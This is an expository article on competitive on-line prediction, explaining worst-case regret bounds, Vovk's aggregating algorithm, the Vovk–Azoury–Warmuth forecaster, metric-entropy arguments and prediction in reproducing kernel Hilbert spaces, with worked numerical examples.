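# Competitive on-line prediction: worst-case regret bounds and what they mean when the outcomes are random

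## The prediction game and what a regret bound promises

Competitive on-line prediction, also called universal prediction of individual sequences, is a branch of learning theory that studies forecasting without assuming anything about how the data arise. A forecaster predicts a series of numbers one at a time and learns each true value only after predicting it. Statistical regression usually assumes that the examples are drawn independently from a probability distribution, and looks for a rule with small expected error. Competitive on-line prediction assumes no distribution, so expected error is undefined. The forecaster's goal is instead to do almost as well, on any data, as the best rule in a class chosen beforehand.

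### The protocol

The theory treats forecasting as a game between two players, Reality and Predictor. In *Metric entropy in competitive on-line prediction*, Vovk divides each round into three moves. Reality first announces a signal x_n, the information Predictor has before forecasting, such as a point in the interval [0, 1] or a list of today's weather readings. Predictor then announces a forecast μ_n. Finally, Reality announces the outcome y_n, a number between −Y and Y, where Y is a constant Predictor knows from the start. Predictor's loss on the round is (y_n − μ_n)².

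Both players see all earlier moves, and Reality sees μ_n before choosing y_n. Reality's choices need not be consistent or random. It may choose each outcome to make Predictor do badly, and a guarantee that holds against such an opponent also holds when the data come from a less hostile source.

A prediction rule is a function D that turns a signal into a forecast and stays the same for the whole game. A prediction strategy is more general, since its forecasts may depend on everything seen so far; Predictor plays a strategy. Comparing Predictor only with rules costs less generality than it seems to, as Vovk notes, because the signal can itself include earlier signals and outcomes. After N rounds, Predictor's total regret against D is its own loss minus the loss of D on the same rounds:

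R_N(D) = Σ (y_n − μ_n)² − Σ (y_n − D(x_n))², with both sums running over n = 1, …, N.

The average regret is R_N(D)/N.

A short game shows how the losses are added up and compared. Let Y = 1 and let the signals lie in [0, 1]. Predictor starts with 0, and in each later round predicts the outcome that followed the earlier signal closest in value to the current one. The benchmark class contains two rules, D₁(x) = 2x − 1 and D₂(x) = −0.2.

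| Round | Signal | Forecast | Outcome | Predictor's loss | Loss of D₁ | Loss of D₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.8 | 1.44 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Total | | | | 1.80 | 0.16 | 2.08 |

Predictor's total regret is 1.64 against D₁ and −0.28 against D₂, or 0.328 and −0.056 per round. Negative regret means that Predictor had a lower total loss than the rule. Most of Predictor's loss comes from round 3, where the signal falls in a part of the interval that the first two rounds gave no information about. D₁ avoids a large loss in that round because it happens to suit this sequence, which nobody could have known before round 1. Every regret bound has this asymmetry, because the forecaster fixes the class of rules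 in advance but is compared with whichever rule turns out best.

A regret bound is a ceiling on R_N(D) that holds whatever Reality does. Vovk, in *On-line regression competitive with reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, proved a typical one. Predictor has a strategy whose total regret is at most

2Y √(c² + 1) (‖D‖ + Y) √N

for every N and every rule D in the class at once. Here ‖D‖ is the norm of D, a number that measures its size and roughness, and c is the embedding constant of the class, the largest absolute value that a function of norm 1 can take. Because √N grows more slowly than N, the average regret against any one rule shrinks towards zero, or below it, at the rate 1/√N.

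### A guarantee relative to a class

Regret bounds in competitive on-line prediction hold for every sequence of outcomes, whereas results in statistics often hold only with high probability or on average. Vovk (2001) makes this difference central to the approach in *Competitive On-line Statistics*.

Regret bounds, however, control the difference between two losses. Suppose that Y = 1 and that Reality answers every negative forecast with the outcome 1 and every other forecast with −1. Predictor then loses at least 1 on every round, whatever its strategy. The regret bound still holds, so every rule of moderate norm must also have lost nearly 1 or more per round on average; otherwise Predictor's regret would exceed the bound. When a forecaster with a regret bound does badly, the bound therefore guarantees only that no rule of moderate norm would have done much better.

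*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025), a tutorial on one family of these methods, stresses that low-regret forecasts are only as good as the baseline, and that nothing can guarantee in advance that the baseline fits the data. In its opening example, the task is to forecast a sequence of T bits so that the average forecast matches the proportion of ones. Forecasting 0 first and then repeating the previous bit each time keeps the two within 1/T of each other for any sequence. But on the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, … this strategy gets every bit wrong, so the guarantee does not help someone who wants to know the next bit.

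In *Worst-case Quadratic Loss Bounds for On-line Prediction of Linear Functions*, Cesa-Bianchi, Long and Warmuth (1993) loosely interpret their bounds as showing that the loss is small "to the extent that the environment is friendly", meaning that some rule whose norm is not too large roughly fits the data. The only optimism in the method is therefore the hope that the chosen class contains such a rule. A richer class is more likely to contain one, but the bound on Predictor's regret will generally be higher.

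The comparison also takes the sequence of outcomes as given. If Reality reacts to forecasts, as a market may react to a published prediction, then a Predictor who had followed D from the start might have met different outcomes, and regret does not measure the loss on those.

### Measuring the roughness of a rule

The Hölder exponent is an informal measure of how irregular a function is. In *Competing with wild prediction rules*, Vovk says that a function D has exponent h if |D(x + dx) − D(x)| scales as |dx|^h for small dx. The functions sin x and |x − 1/2| both have exponent 1; the corner in |x − 1/2| doesn't lower its exponent because the slope stays bounded. A typical path of Brownian motion, the jagged random curve used to model diffusing particles, has exponent 1/2. If dx becomes 100 times smaller, the change in sin x becomes about 100 times smaller, but the change in a Brownian path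 becomes only about 10 times smaller.

A regret bound uses a number for each rule, given by a norm. A norm assigns a length to every function so that only the zero function has length zero, doubling a function doubles its length, and the length of a sum never exceeds the sum of the lengths. A Banach space is a space of functions (or other vectors) with a norm, in which every sequence whose members get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit in the space. A Hilbert space is a Banach space whose norm comes from an inner product, which defines angles as well as lengths.

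Sobolev spaces contain functions whose values and derivatives are bounded on average. The simplest Sobolev norm on [0, 1] is given by

‖f‖² = ∫ f(t)² dt + ∫ f′(t)² dt.

Under this norm sin x has length 1, because the squares of the sine and the cosine add up to 1. The length of |x − 1/2| is √(13/12), about 1.04. A sine curve with ten full waves on the interval has length about 44, although it never rises above 1. A Brownian path has no derivative, so the space does not contain it.

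The derivative term is necessary. With the first integral alone, a spike of height 1 and width 0.0001 would have norm 0.01, so a rule with a very small norm could be exactly right at the one signal Reality chose. With the derivative term, two functions that are close in norm are close at every point. A Hilbert space with this property is called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS. For the Sobolev space above, the embedding constant c is √(coth 1), about 1.15.

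The rule D₁(x) = 2x − 1 has norm √(13/3), about 2.08, so with Y = 1 the bound limits Predictor's total regret against it to roughly 9.4√N. A Predictor who always forecasts 0 already has an average regret of at most 1, so the bound adds nothing until about round 88. It guarantees an average regret of at most 0.1 only after about 8,800 rounds. The guarantee is this slow for a straight line because the same strategy must also limit regret against every other function in the space.

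For functions too rough to have a derivative, one can replace the slope with a difference quotient. Take a smoothness s between 0 and 1, an exponent p, and signals of dimension m. Vovk uses the fractional Sobolev norm ‖f‖_{s,p}, whose p-th power is

∫ |f(x)|^p dx + ∫∫ ( |f(x) − f(y)| / |x − y|^s )^p dx dy / |x − y|^m.

The Hölder norm is the limiting case of infinite p. It is the greatest value of |f(x)| or the greatest value of |f(x) − f(y)| / |x − y|^s over all pairs of points, whichever is larger. A function is Hölder continuous of order s if this norm is finite. Typical Brownian paths are Hölder continuous of every order s below 1/2 but of no order above it.

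The Hölder norm depends on the worst pair of points, so bad behaviour in one place can exclude a function that is otherwise well behaved. For example, the square root √x on [0, 1] is steep only near 0, but this limits its Hölder order to 1/2, even though it belongs to the Sobolev space with p = 2 for every s below 1. Conversely, on a bounded domain, a function that is Hölder continuous of order s lies in the Sobolev spaces of every smaller order.

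Among these spaces, only those with p = 2 are Hilbert spaces. The theory also needs s > m/p, which ensures that the functions are continuous and that their values at each point are bounded in terms of their norm. For one-dimensional signals and p = 2, this condition becomes s > 1/2, which narrowly excludes Brownian paths. A class that includes them needs p > 2, so it is a Banach space but not a Hilbert space, and the guarantee is weaker.

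### Why the bound grows with the norm

Vovk showed that no strategy has a single regret bound that holds for all prediction rules, however rough. In his counterexample, Reality spaces its signals along the real line, x_n = 2n, and always chooses whichever of the outcomes Y and −Y has the opposite sign to the forecast, so Predictor loses at least Y² on every round.

Once the outcomes are known, we can build a rule with a triangular bump of height αy_n over each of the N signals, for some α between 0 and 1. The bumps do not overlap, so the rule misses each outcome by (1 − α)Y, and its total loss is (1 − α)²Y²N. Predictor's regret against it is at least (2α − α²)Y²N. In the Hilbert space that Vovk chose for this purpose, the rule has norm α(Y/c)√N, so a better fit requires a larger norm.

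With Y = c = 1 and N = 100, Predictor's regret is at least 19 against the construction's rule of norm 1 and at least 75 against its rule of norm 5. Against its rule of norm 10, which fits every outcome perfectly, the regret is at least 100, or one unit of loss per round. The guarantee that average regret vanishes still holds, because it concerns one fixed rule as N grows, but average regret cannot shrink equally fast against all rules. Vovk describes the allowance as a "start" that Predictor needs on rules of large norm.

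### A rule that no strategy can match

Some rules stay out of reach however long the game lasts. Let the signals come from [−1, 1], let Y = 1, and let sign(μ) be 1 when μ is zero or positive and −1 when μ is negative. Whatever strategy Predictor uses, Vovk lets Reality play

x_n = sign(μ_1)/3 + sign(μ_2)/9 + … + sign(μ_{n−1})/3^{n−1},

starting from x_1 = 0, and then y_n = 1 if μ_n is negative and y_n = −1 otherwise. Predictor has the wrong sign on every round and loses at least 1 each time.

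Let x* be the limit of the signals, and let D forecast −1 to the left of x* and 1 from x* onwards. This threshold rule makes no errors. If the forecast μ_n is positive or zero, the outcome is −1 and the next signal moves to the right by 1/3^n. All later moves together come to at most half that distance, so x* lies to the right of x_n, and D correctly forecasts −1 at x_n. If μ_n is negative, the same argument holds with the signs and directions reversed.

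Suppose Predictor's first four forecasts are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and −0.3. Then the first four outcomes are −1, 1, −1 and 1, and the first five signals are 0, 0.333, 0.222, 0.259 and 0.247. After these four rounds, the threshold must lie between 0.241 and 0.253. Predictor's forecasts determine the point that Reality is closing in on, and Predictor's average regret against D never falls below 1.

The construction is artificial, because after 34 rounds neighbouring signals differ by less than 10⁻¹⁶, a difference no physical measurement would detect. But a guarantee for every sequence has to cover this one, so the benchmark class cannot contain all threshold rules.

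The difficulty disappears if the competing rules must be continuous. The signals cluster around x*, where a continuous rule must give nearly the same forecast for all of them, so it cannot follow outcomes that keep jumping between −1 and 1. A continuous rule can imitate the threshold for a while with a steep ramp, but its norm grows with the steepness. On an interval of length 1, a ramp from −1 to 1 of width 3⁻¹⁰ has a Sobolev norm of about 486, and each further tripling of the steepness multiplies the norm by about 1.7. The regret bound against such ramps soon exceeds any loss Predictor could suffer. Vovk also argues for excluding discontinuous rules on principle, because it is natural to compete only with rules that someone could compute, and many regard continuity as a necessary condition for computability.

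### Competing with every continuous rule

Vovk calls a prediction strategy universally consistent if, for every compact set A of signals (in Euclidean space, a closed and bounded set) and every continuous rule D, the upper limit of the average regret against D is at most zero whenever all the signals lie in A. The name comes from statistics, where Charles Stone proved in 1977 that some procedures approach the best possible expected loss when the examples are independent draws.

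The restriction to compact sets is necessary. On the whole real line, Reality could give the signal 2n on round n and choose outcomes that make Predictor lose at least Y² every round, and some continuous function would still pass through all the outcomes.

The regret bound can be used to prove that universally consistent strategies exist for signals in any Euclidean space. Some RKHSs, including the Sobolev space above, are universal, meaning that their members can approximate any continuous function on a compact set arbitrarily closely. Given a continuous rule f and a tolerance ε, such a space has a member D within ε/(8Y) of f everywhere on A. Replacing f by D changes the average loss by at most ε/2. The upper bound on the average regret against D shrinks as 1/√N, so this regret is below ε/2 from some round on. From that round on, Predictor's average loss exceeds that of f by at most ε.

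The argument doesn't determine how many rounds must pass before "some round on" begins. A rougher f needs an approximation D of larger norm, which increases that number. No single number of rounds is enough for all continuous rules. For any N, Reality can play the first N rounds of the threshold game, and a ramp steep enough to separate those N signals will then have no loss, while Predictor loses at least N. Universal consistency is therefore a minimal requirement, and to get useful bounds we have to specify a smaller class of rules and a norm.

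### Origins

Vovk traces competitive on-line regression to Foster's *Prediction in the Worst Case* (1991). From an arbitrary countable set of predictors, Foster constructed a single predictor at least as strong as each of them on every data sequence, measuring strength by mean squared error. His finite-sample bounds hold uniformly over all possible data. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (journal version 1996) then analysed gradient descent, which corrects a linear rule a little after each error, in arbitrary inner product spaces. They applied the results to smooth functions, using the size of the derivative as the norm, and credited Jan Mycielski and Vance Faber with earlier work on the case where some rule fits the data perfectly.

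These results compared predictions only with rules whose norm stayed below a limit set in advance, which prevented universal consistency even when the underlying space was rich enough. In 2002 Peter Auer, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Claudio Gentile noticed that one could merge strategies designed for different limits, but they did not develop the idea. Vovk's 2005 paper on Hilbert spaces removed the limit and appears to contain the first explicit statement that universally consistent on-line strategies exist. Within weeks, his work on "wild" prediction rules extended the bounds to Banach spaces, and so to functions as rough as Brownian paths. His 2006 paper on metric entropy uses one simple method to cover classes of many different sizes. Vovk claimed no real novelty for the paper and hoped it would be useful as a survey.

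## Mixing a finite list of rules

The simplest benchmark class is a finite list of prediction rules. If Predictor always follows the rule with the lowest loss so far, Reality can make Predictor's regret grow linearly. Suppose Y = 1 and the list contains only the constant forecasts 1 and −1. If Reality always chooses the opposite of Predictor's forecast, Predictor loses 4 on every round. One of the two rules is right each time, so the better one loses at most 2 per round on average, and Predictor's regret averages at least 2 per round.

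The aggregating algorithm, which Vovk introduced in 1990, avoids this by never committing to a single rule. It gives every rule a weight that shrinks as the rule's losses accumulate, and it combines all the forecasts.

### The aggregating algorithm

Let D_1, D_2, … be a list of rules with positive initial weights w_1, w_2, … that sum to 1, and fix a learning rate η > 0. In round n, Predictor does the following.

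1. Multiply each w_i by exp(−ηL_i), where L_i is the total loss of D_i in the earlier rounds, and rescale the results so that they sum to 1. Call the new weights p_i.
2. For each possible outcome y, compute g(y) = −(1/η) ln Σ p_i exp(−η(y − D_i(x_n))²). This is a kind of average of the losses that the rules would suffer if y occurred.
3. Announce a forecast μ_n whose loss (y − μ_n)² is at most g(y) for every y between −Y and Y.

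If Predictor can always carry out the third step, the regret bound follows in a few lines. Let W_n be the sum of w_i exp(−ηL_i) over all rules after n rounds, so that W_0 = 1. By the definition of the weights, g(y_n) equals −(1/η) ln(W_n/W_{n−1}). Adding up over N rounds, the intermediate terms cancel, and Predictor's total loss is at most −(1/η) ln W_N. Since W_N is at least as large as any one of its terms, this is at most

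L_i + (1/η) ln(1/w_i)

for every rule D_i in the list, where L_i is now its loss over all N rounds.

The third step is always possible with the learning rate Vovk uses, η = 1/(8Y²). As a function of μ, exp(−η(y − μ)²) is a bell curve with its peak at y, and with this η the curve is concave up to a distance of 2Y from the peak. Forecasts and outcomes in [−Y, Y] are at most 2Y apart, and moving a forecast from outside the interval to the nearer end only reduces its loss. The value of a concave function at an average is at least the average of its values, so the weighted average of the rules' forecasts satisfies the third step. The total regret against D_i is then at most 8Y² ln(1/w_i).

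A better choice of forecast allows η = 1/(2Y²) and reduces the bound to 2Y² ln(1/w_i). Zhdanov (2011), in *Theory and Applications of Competitive Prediction*, gives a full proof. Consider first only the two extreme outcomes, and represent each forecast μ by the point with coordinates exp(−η(Y + μ)²) and exp(−η(Y − μ)²). As μ runs from −Y to Y, these points trace a curve, which is concave exactly when η is at most 1/(2Y²). Any weighted average of points on the curve then lies on or below it, so some single forecast does at least as well as the average for both extreme outcomes. One such forecast is

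μ_n = (g(−Y) − g(Y)) / (4Y).

The ratio of exp(−ηg(y)) to exp(−η(y − μ_n)²) is a weighted sum of exponentials whose exponents are linear in y, because the y² terms cancel. Such a sum is convex in y, so if it is at most 1 at both ends of the interval, it is also at most 1 for the outcomes in between.

*Long-Term Online Smoothing Prediction Using Expert Advice* gives both limits. Squared loss is "mixable" up to 1/(2Y²), meaning that a suitable forecast exists, but the weighted average is guaranteed to be suitable only up to 1/(8Y²).

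The two-rule game from the previous section illustrates the algorithm. Its rules are D₁(x) = 2x − 1 and D₂(x) = −0.2. Each starts with weight 1/2, and η = 1/2 because Y = 1.

| Round | Weight of D₁ | Forecast of D₁ | Forecast of D₂ | Predictor's forecast | Outcome | Predictor's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.384 | −0.4 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.500 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.297 | −0.4 | 0.01 |
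| 3 | 0.505 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.173 | 0.8 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.622 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.346 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.690 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.075 | 0.4 | 0.11 |

Predictor's total loss is 0.57 and D₁'s is 0.16, so the regret is 0.41, well within the bound of 2 ln 2, about 1.39. Most of the regret comes from round 3, the first round in which the two rules disagree strongly.

With 100 equally weighted rules and Y = 1, the total regret is at most 2 ln 100, about 9.2, however long the game lasts. After 1,000 rounds, that is less than 0.01 per round. Doubling the number of rules adds only 2 ln 2 to the bound.

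Whether the regret bound can stay constant as N grows depends on the shape of the loss function. *Generalised Mixability, Constant Regret, and Bayesian Updating* (2014) credits Vovk with the converse result, that only mixable losses allow constant regret. The absolute error |y − μ| is not mixable. For losses assumed only to be convex, Vovk's *Competing with stationary prediction strategies* uses a variant whose learning rate falls as 1/√n, and the regret bound against each rule grows as √N.

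The list may also be infinite, as long as the weights sum to 1. For example, with w_i = 6/(π²i²), the bound for the thousandth rule is about 28.6 when Y = 1. On a compact set of signals, some infinite list of continuous rules comes arbitrarily close to every continuous rule, so mixing such a list is another way to get a universally consistent strategy.

### Linear rules

Linear rules forecast θ·x_n, where x_n is a list of m numbers and θ is a list of m coefficients. There are too many of them to list, but Predictor can replace the initial weights by a probability density over θ and the sums by integrals. With a Gaussian density proportional to exp(−aη‖θ‖²), where a > 0 is a constant and ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared coefficients, the integrals have an exact solution. The resulting strategy is the Vovk–Azoury–Warmuth forecaster, which Vovk and, independently, Katy Azoury and Manfred Warmuth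 discovered. Its forecast is

μ_n = b′A⁻¹x_n, where A = aI + Σ_{i≤n} x_i x_i′ and b = Σ_{i<n} y_i x_i.

Here I is the identity matrix and the prime denotes transposition. The calculation takes on the order of m² operations per round and doesn't require Predictor to know Y.

The regret bound again comes from −(1/η) ln W_N, with an integral in place of the sum. The loss of the rule θ plus a‖θ‖² is a quadratic function of θ, so the integral is Gaussian, and its value depends only on the minimum of this function and on a determinant. If no coordinate of any signal exceeds X in absolute value, the total regret against θ is at most

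a‖θ‖² + mY² ln(1 + NX²/a).

Vovk, in *Competitive On-Line Linear Regression*, shows that no strategy can improve the factor mY² in front of the logarithm.

Straight lines in one variable are linear rules with signals (1, x), and polynomials of degree d are linear rules with m = d + 1. For D₁(x) = 2x − 1 on [0, 1], with a = Y = 1, the bound is 5 + 2 ln(1 + N). After 8,800 rounds this is about 23, compared with about 880 for the Sobolev space in the previous section.

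The forecaster closely resembles ridge regression, a standard statistical method that forecasts with the θ minimising a‖θ‖² + Σ_{i<n} (y_i − θ·x_i)². The Vovk–Azoury–Warmuth forecaster adds the term (θ·x_n)² to this expression, as if the current signal had already occurred with the outcome 0. When m = 1, the two forecasts are

x_n Σ_{i<n} x_i y_i / (a + Σ_{i<n} x_i²) for ridge regression, and

x_n Σ_{i<n} x_i y_i / (a + Σ_{i≤n} x_i²) for the Vovk–Azoury–Warmuth forecaster.

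The extra term pulls the forecast towards zero, most strongly when the current signal is large compared with the earlier ones. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) derives the same method without weights. The part (θ·x_n)² in the expansion of (y_n − θ·x_n)² is known before the outcome, so Predictor can already include it in the penalty on θ.

Vovk illustrates the difference between ridge regression and the Vovk–Azoury–Warmuth forecaster with an example in which each signal is far larger than the one before and the outcomes alternate between 1 and −1. Ridge regression extrapolates from the previous round, so even when its forecasts are truncated to [−1, 1], it predicts the previous outcome and loses about 4 per round. The Vovk–Azoury–Warmuth forecaster stays near 0 and loses about 1. On bounded signals ridge regression also has logarithmic regret, but with a weaker guarantee. Zhdanov proves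 a bound for truncated ridge regression with 4Y² in place of Y², and notes that Vovk's example rules out any coefficient below about 2.16Y².

The guarantee is relative to a single θ used for the whole game. *Online Linear Regression in Dynamic Environments via Discounting* (2024) considers outcomes that equal −1 in the first half of the game and 1 in the second. If the signal is always 1, the forecaster's predictions rise only from −1 to about 0 during the second half, and it loses about N in total. The best fixed rule also loses N, so the regret bound holds, but a competitor that could change its rule once would lose nothing. Giving less weight to old examples helps with such changes, and *A hierarchical Vovk-Azoury-Warmuth forecaster with discounting for online regression in RKHS* (2025) extends this approach to reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces.

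*A Memory Efficient Unified Algorithm for Online Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems* (2026) runs one copy of the forecaster for each coordinate of the output and adds up their regrets. *Self-Normalized Martingales and Uniform Regret Bounds for Linear Regression* (2026) studies the forecaster with a = 0, for which the standard bound is useless, and proves a high-probability bound under an additional smoothness assumption.

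### Covering an infinite class

For classes that are not linear, Predictor can return to a finite list by using an ε-net, a finite set of rules in the class such that every member of the class is within ε of one of them at every signal. The metric entropy H_ε of the class is the base-2 logarithm of the size of the smallest ε-net, which is roughly the number of bits needed to identify a rule to within ε.

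Suppose that Predictor mixes the rules of the smallest ε-net with equal weights. The regret against the best of them is at most 2Y² ln 2 · H_ε. Replacing a rule in the class by its neighbour in the net changes its loss by at most 4Yε per round. The total regret against any rule in the class is therefore at most

2Y² ln 2 · H_ε + 4YεN.

A smaller ε increases the first term and reduces the second.

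A finite list of zigzag lines can approximate all the rules from [0, 1] to [−1, 1] whose slope never exceeds 1 in absolute value. For a whole number k, divide [0, 1] into k steps of length ε = 1/k. The list contains every zigzag that starts at one of k evenly spaced heights and rises or falls by ε on each step. Every rule has a zigzag that stays within ε of it, because the zigzag can go up or down at each step to follow the rule. Predictor can truncate any zigzag that leaves [−1, 1]. The list has k·2^k zigzags, so the number of bits grows roughly as 1/ε. For Y = 1 and N = 10,000, the bound on total regret is about 4,018 with k = 10, 481 with k = 170, and 1,440 with k = 1,000. Of these, k = 170 is close to the best choice, and its bound amounts to 0.048 per round.

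In this example the best ε depends on N. To avoid fixing N in advance, Vovk mixes nets for ε = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, giving the i-th net a total weight of 6/(π²i²). This adds only order log log(1/ε) to the regret.

### From entropy to regret

If the metric entropy grows as (1/ε)^γ, Predictor chooses ε to minimise (1/ε)^γ + εN, up to constants. The two terms are equal when ε = N^(−1/(γ+1)), which gives a bound that grows as N^(γ/(γ+1)).

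For functions of smoothness s on an m-dimensional box, Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Tikhomirov showed that γ = m/s. When s is at most 1, this follows because a function of bounded Hölder norm changes by at most about ε across a cell of side ε^(1/s), the box contains about (1/ε)^(m/s) such cells, and a few bits describe the change from one cell to the next. When s is above 1, smoothness s means that the k-th derivatives are Hölder continuous of order α, where s = k + α, k is a whole number and 0 < α ≤ 1. Substituting γ = m/s gives regret of order N^(m/(m+s)). The same rate holds for bounded sets in the fractional Sobolev spaces with s > m/p.

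Regret grows more slowly with N as the smoothness s increases, and faster as the dimension m increases. For m = 1, the rate is √N when s = 1 and N^(1/3) when s = 2. For m = 10 and s = 1, it is N^(10/11), so the average regret after a million rounds is still about 0.28, ignoring constant factors.

Analytic functions, which equal the sum of a power series near every point, have much smaller entropy. Vovk's examples include periodic functions with a bounded analytic extension to a strip of the complex plane around the real line. A trigonometric polynomial approximates such a function with an error that shrinks exponentially in its degree, so about log(1/ε) coefficients are enough for an error of ε. Each coefficient needs about log(1/ε) bits, so the entropy is of order log²(1/ε). With ε = 1/N, the regret is of order log² N.

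| Benchmark class | Order of metric entropy | Order of the regret bound |
|---|---|---|
| Linear rules in m dimensions, with bounded coefficients | m log(1/ε) | m log N |
| Analytic functions of one variable in Vovk's examples | log²(1/ε) | log² N |
| Functions of smoothness s in m dimensions | (1/ε)^(m/s) | N^(m/(m+s)) |
| Lipschitz rules whose signals are themselves functions of smoothness s in m dimensions | exponential in (1/ε)^(m/s) | N/(log N)^(s/m) |

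The signals in the last row could be blurred images, which assign a brightness to each point of a square. With m = 2 and s = 1, the average regret shrinks as 1/√(log N), so Predictor would need N^100 rounds instead of N to reduce it tenfold.

A class of small entropy can nevertheless be universal. Periodic analytic functions approximate every continuous periodic function, so a strategy designed for them also has a guarantee against rougher rules. Vovk found that its regret against periodic functions of smoothness s is of order N^(2/(s+2)), compared with N^(1/(s+1)) for a strategy designed for that smoothness. The first rate is the one that a strategy designed for smoothness s/2 has against functions of that smoothness.

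### Rules of unknown norm

An ε-net is finite only if the class is limited in size, for example to rules of norm at most 1. To compete with a whole function space, Predictor can prepare one strategy for rules of norm at most 2, another for norm at most 4, another for norm at most 8, and so on. The aggregating algorithm can mix these strategies just as it mixes rules, because its proof uses only their forecasts. The tenth strategy, for norm at most 1,024, covers a rule of norm 1,000. If the i-th strategy has weight 6/(π²i²) and Y = 1, not knowing that rule's norm in advance adds only about 10.2 to the bound.

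The larger ball also has larger entropy. Covering a ball of radius R to within ε takes as many rules as covering the unit ball to within ε/R, so the regret against a rule of norm R grows as (RN)^(γ/(γ+1)). For γ = 1, a norm 100 times as large makes the bound about 10 times as large.

In finite dimensions, the same construction gives a regret bound that grows only with the logarithm of ‖θ‖. The bound for the Vovk–Azoury–Warmuth forecaster contains ‖θ‖² because the Gaussian density gives very little weight to rules with large coefficients. Vovk describes the quadratic term as a trade-off for computational efficiency.

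### Computation and rough rules

The first weakness of the metric entropy method is that it is inefficient. The net of 170-step zigzags contains about 2.5 × 10⁵³ rules, and a direct implementation would update the weight of each one in every round. The proof shows that a strategy with the stated regret exists, but does not give a practical way to run it. Linear rules are an exception because the Gaussian integrals have a simple formula.

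The second weakness is that the exponents are too large for rough functions. The term 4YεN pessimistically assumes that the approximation error has its worst possible effect in every round. For one-dimensional signals with smoothness near 1/2, roughly that of a Brownian path, the method's regret bound grows as N^(2/3). Defensive forecasting, which chooses each forecast so that no continuous betting strategy from a given family can profit from it, gives a bound of approximately N^(1/2). After a million rounds, these rates are 10,000 and 1,000 before constants. In Vovk's comparison, defensive forecasting has the better exponent when s is below m. When s is above m, mixing a finite list has the better exponent, because the defensive forecasting bounds he considers never grow more slowly than √N.

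## Competing with smooth functions in a Hilbert space

To compete with Lipschitz rules on [0, 1], the metric entropy method would have to track some 10⁵³ zigzag lines. If the benchmark class is a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, Predictor can manage with one cubic equation per round. Vovk proved that this strategy has the regret bound quoted in the first section,

2Y √(c² + 1) (‖D‖ + Y) √N

for every N and every rule D in the space, where c is the embedding constant. Predictor does not need to know N or ‖D‖ in advance.

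On [0, 1], the Sobolev space from the first section contains all the rules that the zigzags approximate, and each of these rules has norm at most √2. With Y = 1 and N = 10,000, the bound for these rules is 734, which is somewhat weaker than the 481 for the best mixture of zigzags, but a laptop can run the strategy.

### Reproducing kernels

In an RKHS, evaluating a function at a point x is a continuous linear operation. A standard theorem on Hilbert spaces turns every such operation into an inner product with a fixed member of the space. So for each x there is a function k_x in the space such that

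f(x) = ⟨k_x, f⟩ for every f.

The reproducing kernel is the function k(x, x′) = ⟨k_x, k_x′⟩, which is also the value of k_x at x′.

For the Sobolev space on [0, 1], which Vovk denotes H¹([0, 1]), the kernel is

k(t, t′) = cosh(min(t, t′)) · cosh(min(1 − t, 1 − t′)) / sinh 1,

where cosh t = (eᵗ + e⁻ᵗ)/2 and sinh t = (eᵗ − e⁻ᵗ)/2. For the point 0 this gives k_0(t) = cosh(1 − t)/sinh 1, a curve that falls from 1.31 at t = 0 to 0.85 at t = 1. Integration by parts confirms that it does its job. The second derivative of k_0 is k_0 itself, so the two integrals in ⟨k_0, f⟩ = ∫ k_0 f dt + ∫ k_0′ f′ dt cancel except for the boundary terms f(1)k_0′(1) − f(0)k_0′(0). The slope of k_0 is 0 at t = 1 and −1 at t = 0, which leaves f(0).

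The kernel also gives the embedding constant c, which is the largest value of √k(x, x), because |f(x)| is at most ‖f‖ √k(x, x) by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, with equality when f is a multiple of k_x. In H¹([0, 1]), k(x, x) is largest at the two ends of the interval, where it equals coth 1, about 1.313, compared with 1.08 in the middle. A function of given norm can rise higher at an end because it has to come down on only one side.

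One can also start from a kernel k. If k is symmetric and the sum of α_i α_j k(x_i, x_j) over all pairs is never negative for any points x_i and coefficients α_i, then k is the reproducing kernel of exactly one RKHS. People often choose a kernel as a measure of similarity between signals and never write down the norm. The Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2σ²)) is a common choice. The kernel ½ exp(−|t − t′|) belongs to the Sobolev space on the whole real line, for which c is about 0.71. The inner product x·x′ of two lists of numbers gives the linear rules of the previous section. Its c is infinite, but the theorem still holds if the signals stay in a set where k(x, x) is bounded and we redefine c as the largest √k(x, x) on that set.

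For signals with m coordinates, the product of m one-dimensional kernels is again a kernel. Its regret bound still grows as √N, even for m = 10, where the bound in the previous section grows as N^(10/11) for functions of smoothness 1. The growth is slower because the product space is much smaller. Its norm includes a mixed derivative of order m, which for m = 2 is ∂²f/∂x∂y. The embedding constant for the product of ten copies of H¹([0, 1]) is (coth 1)⁵, about 3.9.

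### From regret to two sums

The proof of the bound starts from the identity

(y − μ)² = (y − D)² + 2(D − μ)(y − μ) − (D − μ)².

The last term can only help Predictor. Dropping it and adding up over the rounds gives

R_N(D) ≤ 2 Σ D(x_n)(y_n − μ_n) − 2 Σ μ_n(y_n − μ_n).

It is therefore enough to keep both sums within a constant times √N of zero. Both are weighted sums of Predictor's errors y_n − μ_n. If Σ D(x_n)(y_n − μ_n) is large, the outcomes tended to exceed the forecasts where D was high, and Predictor should have moved its forecasts towards D. If Σ μ_n(y_n − μ_n) is far below zero, the forecasts were too extreme, and shrinking them all towards 0 would have reduced the loss.

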